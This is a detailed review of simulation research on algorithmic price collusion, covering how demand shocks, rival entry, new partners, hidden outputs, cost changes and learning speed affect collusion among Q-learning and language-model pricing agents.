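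Harder learning is a more likely explanation for this fall than the temptation to cheat, because in the classic models hidden demand doesn't make collusion any harder if past prices are visible. With a learning rate of 0.15, each entry in the table is roughly an average over the last dozen visits to that cell. For a seller charging 1.70, shocks of 0.25 leave a typical error of about 0.010 in the profit part of that average. Lowering the price by one step on the grid would raise current profit by only about 0.009, so the noise is large enough to hide the difference between neighbouring prices. Consistent with this explanation, equilibrium play became less common as the shocks grew, but rivals responded to price cuts about as strongly, and for about as long, as they did without shocks.

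A January 2019 version of the paper used different settings, including less similar products and a slower learning rate. In that version, shocks that raised or lowered the demand parameter by 10 percent reduced Δ from 0.80 to 0.72, a fall of similar size.

### A rival that comes and goes

In another test, an outsider had a 0.1 percent chance of entering or leaving the market each period, so it stayed in or out for 1,000 periods on average. In a second version, the chance was 0.01 percent and the average was 10,000 periods. The algorithms' input included whether the outsider had been active in the previous period. The figures in the table are for a market that alternated between two sellers and three.

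Calvano and colleagues judged that random entry and exit hindered collusion more than any other change they tried. It lowered Δ to 0.58 or 0.57. Some of that fall comes from having a third seller half the time, but a market that spent half its time at the two-seller Δ of 0.85 and half at the three-seller Δ of 0.64 would still average about 0.75.

In the deviation test, rivals barely responded to a price cut, and undercutting was profitable in more than half of the runs. Prices in those runs were above the competitive level but not collusive in the strict sense, because no effective punishment supported them. A Δ of 0.58 therefore overstates how much of the original collusion survived.

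The researchers blamed a combination of uncertainty and a larger table. With three sellers the table has about 50,000 cells instead of 3,375, and they hadn't given the algorithms any more time to explore it. This matters, because in the market with three permanent sellers, more exploration and a slower learning rate raised Δ from 0.64 to 0.75. But that market needs a table nearly as large as the market with entry and exit does, and its algorithms punished price cuts even before the extra exploration, so table size can't be the whole explanation.

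However, poor learning can produce the same pattern even in a market that never changes. When Calvano and colleagues gave two permanent sellers a memory of two periods instead of one, the table grew to about 760,000 cells. Δ fell to 0.57, and undercutting was profitable in 56 percent of runs. The entry test therefore can't show how much of the damage comes from the changing market and how much from algorithms that haven't explored enough.

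The 2019 version makes the result look less secure. There, Calvano and colleagues found a Δ of 0.76 when the outsider stayed for 100 periods on average and 0.86 when it stayed for 1,000, compared with 0.80 for two permanent sellers. The algorithms also punished price cuts much as they did in the two-seller market. Several settings changed between the two versions, so it isn't clear which change made entry so much more harmful in the published experiment.

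### A new partner

Both of these tests measured the algorithms under the conditions they had trained in. In the rematching test, by contrast, Calvano and colleagues took algorithms that had finished learning, gave each one a new partner from another run, and let them keep playing. The algorithms could still revise their tables, but they no longer tried random prices.

Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 when each algorithm faced a new partner. Each had learned to keep prices high with its original partner, but hardly any of that carried over. Two algorithms that both charge 1.78 may still react quite differently to every other pair of prices. When they meet, neither responds as the other's table predicts, and prices fall.

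Profits then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although Δ ended up somewhat lower than before. The algorithms adapted without random exploration because the prices they had been choosing now earned less than estimated. Each shortfall lowered the chosen price's entry in the table until another price in the row had a higher entry. When the researchers switched random exploration back on, Δ returned to 0.84.

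Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also repeated the test with learning switched off, to measure only how well what an algorithm had already learned worked with a new partner. They used an index based on prices instead of profits, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. It fell from 0.669 with the original partner to 0.134 with a new one. The fall was just as large when they matched algorithms whose original pairs had settled on the same price. So the algorithms failed because they lacked the matching reactions that would bring them back to a shared price, not because they aimed at different prices.

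A sudden change of rival therefore destroys this kind of collusion at first, but continued learning rebuilds most of it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that recovery took tens of thousands of periods. In a real market where each period lasted an hour, 40,000 periods would take about four and a half years. If firms replaced or retrained their software more often than that, algorithms that learn this slowly might never return to high prices. The test doesn't show whether this would happen, because it changed rivals only once and kept demand and costs the same. The new rival had also already learned to charge high prices.

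The 2019 version also tests a lasting change, in which a third seller with no experience enters permanently after two algorithms have finished learning. The newcomer experimented, while the other two kept updating their tables but did not experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported a Δ of 0.74, the same as when three sellers learned together from the start, and the newcomer gained about as much as the others. They called their results on mismatched algorithms highly preliminary, but this one suggests that algorithms can learn to collude with a permanent entrant if they have enough time.

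### Why these markets are still stationary

An unfamiliar seller cut Δ to 0.20, but an outsider that repeatedly entered and left cut it only to 0.58. The permanent sellers were familiar with this outsider because it was the same algorithm each time and learned alongside them. Learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods or more, while the outsider stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 at a time. Over 1.5 million periods, it would enter or leave about 1,500 times in the first version of the test and 150 times in the second. By the end of training, the permanent sellers had one set of prices for when it was present and another for when it was absent.

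The odds of entry, exit and each demand level also stayed the same, so both markets were stationary. Of these tests, only the rematching and the late entrant come close to a market that changes after training.

The 2019 version acknowledged this limit in its conclusion. Calvano and colleagues wrote that the algorithms learn to collude "in stationary environments", and they listed structural breaks (lasting changes in how a market works) among the features a more realistic model might include. They also thought that firms would have to let their algorithms keep learning in the real market if conditions there were changeable, which makes slow learning a bigger problem. The matching sentence in the published conclusion leaves out the words about stationary environments.

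### Price cuts with an innocent explanation

The 2020 experiments included sellers with different costs. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.5, Δ fell only from 0.85 to 0.76. But those costs stayed fixed, so the algorithms had all of training to adapt to the difference.

Calvano and colleagues didn't test persistent firm-specific shocks, but they conceded that such shocks might make collusion hard to sustain because a rival couldn't easily tell cheating from a response to new conditions. Their later work studied a related problem, in which demand is hidden and firms can't see their rivals' prices.

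If two sellers both charge 1.78 and one drops to 1.66 because its costs have fallen, the other responds as it would to cheating, because in the standard set-up its table has a single row for that pair of prices. In the 2020 experiments, sellers usually responded to a cut by lowering their own price, then returned to the old price after several periods. If the first seller's costs were still low by then, it might have good reason to cut again.

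## 2021 onward: hidden demand shocks and fluctuating costs

Demand was random in some of the 2020 experiments, but prices were public, so an algorithm could always detect undercutting by its rival. Calvano and colleagues removed that information in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, which puts Q-learning programs into a version of Green and Porter's market.

### One price, two explanations

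Two firms with zero costs sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. Their total output and the state of demand determine the price:

$$p_t=d_t-(q_{1,t}+q_{2,t})$$

Demand, $d_t$, is 290 or 310 with equal probability each period, and the firms choose their outputs before they know which. At the average demand of 300, competing firms produce 100 each, the price is 100, and each earns 10,000. If they maximise their joint profit instead, they produce 75 each, the price is 150, and each earns 11,250. Perfect collusion therefore raises profits by only 12.5 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the standard price-setting market.

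Each algorithm picks one of 15 outputs between 70 and 105. Its table has a row for each of the 37 possible prices in the previous period and a column for each output, which makes 555 cells. It does not record even its own last output. The discount factor and the rates of learning and exploration are the same as in the main 2020 experiment.

Suppose both firms produce 80. The price is 150 when demand is strong and 130 when it is weak. But if demand is strong and one firm raises its output to 100, the price is also 130, and the other firm can't tell whether demand is weak or its rival has cheated. Roughly a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way, though very high and very low prices have only one explanation.

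Random demand can hinder learning even when firms see everything, so Calvano and colleagues also ran the market with visible outputs and with fixed demand. The table shows the average profit gain Δ over 1,000 runs.

| What the algorithms see | Fixed demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Five demand levels, 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| The last price only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

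With two demand levels, shocks lower Δ by 13 points when the algorithms observe only the price and by 4 points when they observe outputs. The researchers attribute the difference of about 9 points to imperfect monitoring. A Δ of 0.76 is still well above the competitive level. If both firms produced the same constant amount, at that Δ each would produce about 87 and the price would be about 126, roughly halfway between the two benchmarks.

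With fixed demand, the algorithms did better when they saw only the price and not their rivals' outputs. The price then reveals total output exactly, and the table is about a sixth of the size, so the same amount of exploration covers each cell more thoroughly. Simpler strategies may also be easier to coordinate. A regulator who hid rivals' outputs to prevent collusion could therefore make it worse when demand is fixed.

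The last column comes from a harder test, in which demand could be up to 50 above or below its average and the algorithms had 27 outputs to choose from. The same subtraction gives an effect of about 18 points for imperfect monitoring. This estimate is less reliable because the fixed-demand figures used in the comparison match the earlier ones to two decimal places, which suggests they come from the market with 15 outputs, not 27.

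Collusion also survived other changes. Δ was 0.73 with three firms and 0.67 with four. Letting the algorithms remember two past prices made almost no difference, but letting them remember three lowered Δ to 0.65, probably because the table became too large to learn well.

When demand shocks had a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next, Δ rose to 0.87. Very little of this rise comes from firms predicting demand and fitting their output to it. With demand levels of 290 and 310, even perfect foresight would add only about 0.01 to the Δ of two firms that already colluded perfectly. More likely, Δ rose because last period's price now helps to predict current demand, so the profits recorded in each row of the table vary less, which helps the algorithm learn.

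### Price wars that fade

An algorithm that remembers only the last price can't track how long a price war has lasted, so it can't end one after a fixed time as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. If it produced more after every low price, the extra output would keep the price low and the war would never end.

The algorithms found a way around this. On average, their output rises smoothly as the previous period's price falls, but the increase is small enough that the price starts to recover. For example, under a made-up rule, each firm produces 87.5 after a price of 125 and adds a quarter of a unit for every unit the price falls below that. If the price drops to 115 and demand is 300 from then on, both firms produce 90 and the price rises to 120. They then produce 88.75 each, and the price rises to 122.5. The shortfall halves every period, so the price war fades without either firm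 having to track how long it has lasted.

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one trained algorithm to expand its output for a period while holding demand constant. The rival expanded too, and both gradually returned to their old outputs. The response was stronger when demand was weak. In the example above, a firm that raises its output from 80 to 100 in weak demand pushes the price down to 110, which is lower than weak demand alone could push it. In strong demand, the same increase gives a price of 130, which weak demand alone often produces.

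The algorithms respond only to the price, so they also start price wars after weak demand when nobody has cheated, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. Unlike those firms' strategy, the algorithms' average strategy has no sharp trigger and no fixed length of punishment. It moved closer to a trigger with the larger demand shocks, when output hardly changed across the higher prices and rose only after lower ones.

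However, the test tracks only what the two firms produced after the forced expansion, not whether the expansion was profitable. Profitability later became the disputed question in the 2020 market.

### Taking turns

Fluctuating costs cause a different problem because they change which price is worth colluding on. Ballestero studied them in the thesis *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, using an alternating-move market from Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018).

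In Klein's original version, two sellers of an identical product have no costs and take turns setting prices, so each price lasts for two periods. Buyers purchase 1 − p units at a price of p, all from the cheaper seller or half from each if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is 0.5, at which each seller earns 0.125 per period. Each algorithm observes only the rival's current price. It can punish a price cut without any memory, because the rival's low price is still in force when its own turn comes.

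Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that patient firms in such a market can settle into either of two patterns. One is a fixed price, which the firms defend with a price war if any of them undercuts it. The other is an Edgeworth cycle, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until the price is so low that one of them goes back to a high price and the undercutting starts again.

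Suppose the possible prices are a sixth apart, from 0 to 1. A cycle might run 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6, 0, then back to 4/6. Each seller would earn about 0.061 per period on average, roughly half the monopoly profit. Klein used this cycle as the competitive benchmark because it approximates the most competitive pattern that fully rational sellers would keep up. A price cycle is therefore evidence of collusion only if sellers earn more than this benchmark profit.

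With these seven prices, Klein found that 667 of 1,000 runs ended at a fixed price where profits were above the benchmark and neither algorithm could do better against the other. In 241 of them, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced a price cut in those runs, it set off a price war that cost the undercutter more than it had gained, and the monopoly price returned within a few periods.

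In each run, prices jumped straight back to the monopoly level, but at different times, so the average across runs recovered gradually. The smooth strategy in the hidden-demand experiment is also an average, taken over 1,000 pairs whose strategies differed widely, so some pairs may have reacted much more abruptly than the average suggests.

With 25 prices instead of seven, most runs ended in price cycles, and hardly any ended with both algorithms playing a best response. The same seller always bore the cost of raising the price, and the other took advantage. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but usually only one of the two sellers earned about as much as it would under full collusion.

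### When costs move

In *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, Ballestero gave the sellers random production costs, and their profits stayed above the competitive level. As long as the uncertainty was not too large, the algorithms could still settle on a fixed price or an Edgeworth cycle, as they do with constant costs. As costs became more uncertain, price wars became the only pattern. Ballestero concluded that uncertainty tends to make collusive outcomes harder to achieve.

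A calculation for Klein's market suggests one reason why the size of the fluctuations matters. If both sellers have a unit cost of c, the monopoly price is (1 + c)/2, so it changes by half as much as the cost. When prices are a sixth apart, 0.5 remains the best available joint price until the cost passes about 0.17, when 0.67 becomes better. Sellers can therefore keep the same price through small cost changes, but large ones give them a reason to change it. With 25 possible prices, a cost just over 0.04 is enough to make a higher price better.

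High profits amid frequent price wars could mean that the wars deter cheating, as in Green and Porter's model, or that the algorithms haven't learned to compete properly.

### Traders who punish and traders who don't

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, separate these two explanations in a simulated financial market. Each period, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay, while noise traders place random orders. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. Other investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above.

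If the asset is worth more than usual, both speculators want to buy, but their orders push the price up and reduce the profit on each unit. Their combined profit is higher if both buy less. A cartel of the two would trade three quarters as much as they would if they competed, the same ratio as 75 to 100 in the output market.

Q-learning programs play the speculators. Each receives the asset's current and previous values and the previous price, but not the rival's order. If last period's price moved a long way towards the asset's value, either the rival traded aggressively or the noise traders happened to push the price the same way.

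Dou and colleagues first set the standard deviation of the noise orders at 0.1, which is tiny compared with a speculator's typical order of roughly 100 to 130 units. Δ was about 0.75. To test for punishment, they added a surprise order that pushed the price against the speculators. An order about 0.25 percent as large as a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average. Surprise orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led the speculators to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that.

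That is much closer to Green and Porter's trigger than the smooth average in the output market. Even the smallest surprise order was two or three times the typical noise in this setting, so ordinary noise would rarely have started a price war.

The researchers then removed the previous price from the algorithms' tables, and Δ fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than a deviation test alone, because it shows that the high profits depended on information the algorithms needed to punish deviations.

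The programs reach this outcome without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when rivals trade at random, aggressive trading looks best, so both programs adopt it as they explore less. It then earns less than estimated because the rival is equally aggressive, and its entries in the table fall. Eventually, cautious trading has the higher entry in the rows where the last price moved only moderately. When both programs trade cautiously, the price again moves moderately, which keeps them in those rows and raises the entries for cautious trading further. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest entry, and this works as the punishment.

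### How noise decides between them

The noise orders had a standard deviation of 100, which made them nearly as large as the speculators' own. Each speculator still earned about 54 per period, almost as much as in a perfect cartel. But when Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade more aggressively for one period, it made a larger profit and its rival didn't react. The discount factor also hardly affected profits, whereas more patient speculators had earned more in the quiet market. If the threat of future punishment had kept profits up, patience should have raised them here too.

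The researchers trace these profits to a learning error in which the algorithm tends to correct its overestimates of an option's value but not its underestimates. Suppose an aggressive order is worth 10 on average and a cautious one 9.5. If noise traders push the price the wrong way a few times, the algorithm's estimate for the aggressive order may fall to 8. It then stops choosing that order, so the estimate stays at 8. If luck pushes the estimate up to 12 instead, the algorithm keeps choosing the aggressive order, and further results bring the estimate back towards 10.

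These mistakes mostly affect aggressive trading, because the effect of a price movement is proportional to the size of the order. The algorithms therefore behave as if they were risk-averse, although they weren't designed to be. Either algorithm could earn more by trading more, but because both make the same mistake, both profit from it.

As noise increased from very low levels, supracompetitive profit (Δ) first fell, because prices became less reliable evidence of a rival's trading, then rose again at higher levels, because the learning error grew. Punishment strategies dominated up to a noise standard deviation of about 3, and learning errors dominated from about 20, with a mixture of the two in between.

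Those thresholds apply to markets with many investors who ignore news. When there are few such investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it sees. Speculators then have to trade cautiously just to keep their information from leaking into the price, so their orders are hard to detect. Here, Dou and colleagues found learning errors and no punishment even with little noise.

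The researchers call both outcomes collusion, nicknaming them "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity", though only the first is collusion in the strict sense. The distinction matters less to other traders than to a regulator, because those traders face poorer liquidity and less accurate prices in either case. A regulator that limits an algorithm's memory may prevent punishment but, they warn, could also make the learning errors worse.

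A summary of separate research by HEC Paris, *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, describes a similar effect among market-making algorithms. More uncertainty weakened competition and widened the spread between their buying and selling prices.

The same learning error may have inflated profits in the output market. There, too, a shock has a larger effect on the more aggressive choice. When a shock lowers the price by 10, a firm producing 105 loses 1,050, while a firm producing 75 loses 750. The algorithms also average out less of the noise because their learning rate is 0.15 instead of 0.01, so each entry reflects about a dozen recent visits instead of about 200.

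By a rough calculation, this leaves a typical error of 2 percent in the profit part of an entry with two demand levels and 8 percent with five. In the noisy trading market, where punishment had disappeared, it is 3 or 4 percent. The output market did show punishment, so learning errors can't fully explain the high profits there. But they might explain why Δ was as high as 0.84 with the largest shocks and visible outputs. Removing the last price from the table, as Dou and colleagues did, would show how much of the profit depends on punishment, but Calvano and colleagues did not report that test.

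### Which shocks these experiments cover

The demand shocks in the output market hit both firms equally and were independent, except in the one test with correlated demand. The algorithms chose their outputs without observing current demand, and got information about it afterwards only through the price and their own profit. In the trading market, the noise orders were independent and moved a price that both speculators paid. When they traded, the speculators observed the asset's value but not the noise. The value was the same for both and also changed independently each period.

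Neither includes firm-specific demand shocks, which Calvano and colleagues listed among the factors that future work should examine. Shared shocks are easier to cope with in one respect, because when demand is weak for everyone, both firms see the same low price and can start and end a price war together. If only one firm lost customers, it might start a price war that its rival had no reason to expect.

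None of the algorithms was given the odds of a shock in advance, but all of them trained under the same odds they later faced. Training often took a very long time, and the trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Firms may be able to train their software for that long in a simulated market first, provided the simulation resembles the real one.

Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by pairing trained algorithms with others from different runs. Δ fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, then rose above 0.60 within a few thousand periods as the algorithms kept learning. In the 2020 price-setting market, the same change had cut Δ to about 0.20. The fall may have been smaller here because each algorithm's table has 37 rows instead of 225, so two tables can differ in fewer ways.

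Facing a new partner is still a smaller change for a program than a change in the market itself. Klein noted that a Q-learning program may have to adapt what it has learned after entry, exit or a shift in cost or demand. Klein also suggested that programs with a built-in model of demand or of their competitors might learn faster.

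## 2021 onward: the dispute over whether a stable market is the worst case

Most of the experiments that found collusion kept the market fixed, and nearly all the others kept the probability of each shock fixed. Some critics think this makes the results misleading. They see a stable market as about the easiest setting for algorithms to collude in, and so the worst case for customers, which would make simulated prices an upper limit on real ones.

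The argument combines four claims from different critics: that algorithms learn too slowly to keep up with a real market, that what they learn works only against one rival in one market, that shocks make cheating hard to recognise, and that simulations leave out the cost of experimenting with prices. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### Learning speed and market speed

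Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took from about 400,000 to several million periods to settle. A seller that changes its price once an hour goes through 8,760 periods a year, so 500,000 periods would take about 57 years. Few products stay on sale that long, and even fewer keep the same costs, customers and rivals.

Slow learning is central to the critique of Q-learning in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). The version published in 2026 concludes that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With the usual discount factor δ of 0.95, everything a firm earns after its first 200 periods is less than 0.01 percent of its total discounted profit, so it would hardly matter to the firm whether its software colludes from period 500,000 onwards. A δ of 0.95 is far too impatient for a firm that reprices every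 hour, but collusion that starts so late would be worth little even to a more patient firm. At one period an hour, 500,000 periods take 57 years, and a firm that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would value a dollar earned then at about 5 cents.

One reply is that Q-learning with a table is unusually slow. Frick's soft actor-critic algorithms needed about 50,000 periods. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites Matthias Hettich's finding that deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, reached collusive prices sooner. Language models are faster still. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient language-model agents entered sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, but sustained collusion did not emerge when a language model faced a trained Q-learning algorithm.

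Dorner doubted in 2021 that more advanced algorithms would solve the problem, because they often need a lot of data. Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, needed the equivalent of more than 40 years of play, which was possible only because many sped-up copies of the games ran at once. The objection still applies to programs that learn pricing from scratch, but less so to language models, which start with general knowledge.

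The table converts these learning times into calendar time. The 40,000 periods for a new rival come from *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), which reports that rematched Q-learning algorithms take about that long to start colluding again.

| What the algorithms learn | Periods | One price a day | One price an hour | One price a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion between two language models | 195 | 6 months | 8 days | 3 hours |
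| Q-learning, collusion with a new rival | 40,000 | 110 years | 4.6 years | 4 weeks |
| Q-learning from scratch, a fast run | 500,000 | 1,370 years | 57 years | 11 months |
| Q-learning from scratch, the 2020 average | 1,500,000 | 4,110 years | 171 years | 2.9 years |

Only sellers with a great many customers could learn to collude as quickly as in the last column, because each period has to be long enough for a seller to find out what its price earned. A shop with 100 sales a day makes one about every 14 minutes, so its profit in any single minute is almost useless for judging a price.

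The second row matters most for a changing market. Suppose a lasting change cuts the profit gain Δ from 0.85 to 0.20, as a new rival did in the 2020 rematching test, and Δ then climbs back evenly over 40,000 periods. If the market changed this way once a year and the algorithms repriced hourly, Δ would reach only about 0.34 before the next change. If they repriced every minute, Δ would recover within a month. Slow learning is therefore an obstacle only if the market changes before the algorithms can recover, and neither the speed of learning nor the frequency of such changes is well known for real markets. Margins at some German fuel stations rose within a couple of years of what looked like the adoption of pricing software, far sooner than the slowest simulations would suggest, but it isn't clear that this software learned its prices by trial and error.

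### Trained in one market, used in another

Firms could avoid the wait by training their algorithms offline, in a simulated market where a million periods take minutes. Calvano and colleagues suggested that algorithms trained this way might collude as soon as they entered a real market. Dorner was sceptical of that too, because an algorithm trained on past market data can't learn how rivals would have reacted to other prices, and a simulation is useful only if it reproduces both the market and the rivals' strategies.

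Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested the idea by following a standard practice in machine learning, judging a program on cases it didn't train on. They trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in the standard two-seller market at eight cost levels between 1.0 and 1.7, with 250 runs at each level. Product quality rose with cost, so competitive and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the prices changed. At a cost of 1.3, for example, the competitive price is about 1.77 and the monopoly price about 2.23, each 0.3 higher than in the standard market. The test was fairly mild, because an algorithm that met a rival with a different cost could still earn the same profits from a shifted set of prices.

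Training took more than two million periods on average. The algorithms then earned a Δ between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level, and responded to price cuts in the usual way. Next, Eschenbaum and colleagues stopped all learning and paired each algorithm with one from another run.

When the new rival had the same cost as the old one, Δ fell to about zero on average. Letting the pair play on until prices settled made no difference. When the new rival had a different cost, Δ was 72 percent lower on average than in training, falling from about 0.80 to 0.22. Oddly, collusion broke down most completely when the two sellers' costs were equal or nearly equal. When costs differed more, the low-cost seller often did well at its rival's expense, so some of the remaining Δ reflects one seller's advantage over the other.

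To find the cause, Eschenbaum and colleagues traced where each pair of tables led from every possible combination of last period's prices. Some pairs returned to their high price from every starting point, while others returned to it from only some and otherwise got stuck at different prices. Even algorithms that had settled on the same high price were incompatible when matched with each other, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found later. The example pairs that Eschenbaum and colleagues matched had several possible resting points, none of them the old high price. They describe this as overfitting, meaning that each algorithm had learned the behavior of one particular partner.

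This is strong evidence that frozen strategies are tailored to a particular rival, but much weaker evidence that they are tailored to a particular market, because the experiment never changed costs while keeping the same two algorithms together. Introducing a new rival was enough to remove nearly all the collusion, so a cost difference could have reduced it little further. Separating the two effects would require changing costs for an established pair of algorithms.

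### What restores collusion

Eschenbaum and colleagues also let the algorithms keep updating their tables after the switch, without trying random prices. Profits were already above the competitive level on average in the first 1,000 periods. By the time prices settled, individual sellers' Δ ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across all cost combinations. Collusion therefore survived a change of both rival and costs when the algorithms could keep learning. The researchers thought the adjustment would still take too long in a real market.

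They then tried a simpler design, in which each algorithm saw only its own last price. In the higher-cost markets, profits were high in training and stayed almost the same against a new partner, but fell when the algorithms continued learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, but algorithms that can't see a rival's price can't punish a cut, so something other than the threat of punishment must have kept prices high.

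They conclude that regulators should worry less about algorithms that meet by chance in the market and more about firms coordinating the design of their algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. In the standard simulations, both firms commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start it at the same moment. *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit agreement. Firms that buy their software from the same supplier might achieve some of this synchronisation without an agreement.

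Other papers are more optimistic about how well training carries over. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment in which people could let an algorithm set their prices, states that a program trained against copies of itself learns strategies that work well against many kinds of opponent. Eschenbaum and colleagues' results contradict this for ordinary Q-learning. The delegation experiment avoided the problem in one respect, because every participant had access to the same trained algorithm, so if two participants both delegated, it would have faced a copy of itself, as in training. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that slightly more complex algorithms, which learn to model their rivals' behaviour, can overcome common objections to the idea that algorithms can collude in real markets.

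Luo and colleagues asked which trained algorithms a sensible firm would choose to deploy. They sorted the algorithms by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it resisted exploitation by a rival. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program that always cooperates does well with a friendly partner, but a rival that always defects exploits it. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, gives the rival a reason to cooperate. Each firm in the experiment chose a type of trained algorithm and a rule for updating it during play.

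When costs were equal, Luo and colleagues found that at least one equilibrium of this choice led to collusion for each family of algorithm they tried, including Q-learning and language models. So collusion after deployment doesn't require firms to choose badly. For Q-learning, though, collusion weakened when the algorithms had less time together, and unequal costs reduced it substantially. But in the 2020 experiments, Δ was still 0.76 with unequal costs. This may be because the algorithms there used identical learning settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each firm choose what suited it.

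### Cheating that looks like a shock

Dorner argues that firms in a complex market need good estimates of the demand their rivals face, or they will start price wars when nobody has cheated, the problem Green and Porter described. In the hidden-demand simulations, this kind of confusion weakened collusion but left most of it in place, though only with shocks that hit both firms equally.

Better prediction could reduce the confusion. Dorner suggests that machine learning might infer a rival's hidden price from sales and demand data, or distinguish cheating from a reasonable response to weak demand. But a program needs past examples with known answers to learn this. Firms most need prediction in markets where they have the least information about rivals, and those markets have the fewest such examples, so prediction would help least there.

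Unstable markets also cause trouble for human cartels. Dorner, citing the German and French competition authorities, notes that instability makes firms less alike and forces them to update their agreements more often. Each update gives the members another chance to disagree and may leave evidence of their talks.

Software could remove much of the work of renegotiating prices when the market changes. An algorithm can change thousands of prices at once, and a firm needs fewer people to carry out a collusive strategy, so fewer people might report it. If the algorithm has already learned a price for each level of demand, it doesn't need a new agreement when demand changes. This holds only for changes that the algorithms encountered in training. After an unfamiliar change, they have to learn new prices together, which takes time, though it doesn't require the meetings that cartels used to hold.

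### The cost of experimenting

Researchers usually measure Δ after the algorithms have settled, so it leaves out the profits that firms give up while trying random prices. In the standard market, firms may not give up any, because two sellers that pick at random from the 15 available prices each earn about 0.28 per period, a Δ of about 0.5. Random pricing earns this much because the researchers, who know both benchmark prices, let the algorithms choose only from prices between them or just outside. A real firm wouldn't know where to set those limits. In the higher-cost markets of Eschenbaum and colleagues, where many of the available prices were too low, two sellers that priced at random earned less than the competitive profit.

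A firm that experiments alone, choosing prices at random from the standard list while its rival stays at the competitive price of 1.47, earns about 0.177 per period. That is 21 percent less than it would earn by also charging 1.47.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, counted the profit that sellers lose by experimenting. Two sellers offered an identical product at whole-number prices from 0 to 6, and the cheaper one took the whole market. Each seller's designer chose a learning rate, a discount factor and a fixed chance of trying a random price. With ten values for each setting, this gave 1,000 possible designs per seller and a million pairs. The researchers ran every pair 40 times for 40,000 periods and scored each design by its average profit over the whole run.

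Only one pair of designs left neither designer with a reason to change. In that pair, both algorithms tried a random price 28 percent of the time and used a discount factor of 0.22. Prices fluctuated, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Since 0.22 is well below 0.5, the classic minimum for collusion with identical products, the designers had in effect chosen algorithms too short-sighted to collude. The two firms' combined profits were highest when one algorithm explored a lot and the other exploited it.

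Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high collusive prices require the designers to cooperate. They also consider the usual practice of reducing exploration over time a poor choice for a competing firm. The million pairs don't test that directly, because the menu offered only fixed rates of exploration.

Demand and costs never changed in this experiment, so the cost of exploring is a reason to think that simulations overstate collusion in stable markets as well as changing ones. It matters more in changing markets only because firms there would have to keep experimenting, or start again after each change.

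### High prices without punishment

These objections all assume that algorithms need stable conditions to build and enforce a collusive arrangement. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, describe a market in which random disturbances repeatedly set off a rise in prices to nearly the monopoly level, without any such arrangement.

Two firms with no costs sell similar products. Firm 1 sells $1-p_1+0.7\,p_2$ units, and firm 2's demand is the mirror image. The competitive price is 0.77 and the monopoly price is 1.67. Each firm cares only about its profit in the current period, so the threat of later punishment would have no effect on it. It doesn't know how its rival sets prices, and uses past data to fit a straight line:

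$$p_{\text{rival}}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\,p_{\text{own}}$$

The slope $\alpha_1$ is the firm's estimate of how much its rival's price rises when it raises its own by 1. Given that estimate, the most profitable price is

$$b=\frac{1+0.7\,\alpha_0}{2\,(1-0.7\,\alpha_1)}$$

Each firm then charges $b$ plus a small random disturbance, which may represent experimentation or a change in its costs. The disturbances are independent, so the two firms' prices are normally unrelated. The estimated slope stays near zero, and both firms charge about 0.77.

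Occasionally, the disturbances happen to move in the same direction several times in a row. Each firm sees the two prices rising and falling together and concludes that its rival follows its lead. If the estimated slope rises to 0.2 while prices are still around 0.77, the best price becomes 0.83, because the firm expects to lose fewer customers when it charges more. Both firms raise their prices at about the same time, and each takes the other's increase as further evidence. A slope of 0.5 would raise the best price from the same starting point to about 0.98, and a slope of 1 would raise it to 1.67. In the simulations, this climb takes only a few periods.

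Near the monopoly price, the firms have no reason to raise prices further, so the joint increases stop. The independent disturbances again account for most of the price movement, and the estimated slope falls. One firm cuts its price sharply, the other follows some time later, and prices return to the competitive level until the next coincidence. An observer could easily mistake this for a cartel with periodic price wars.

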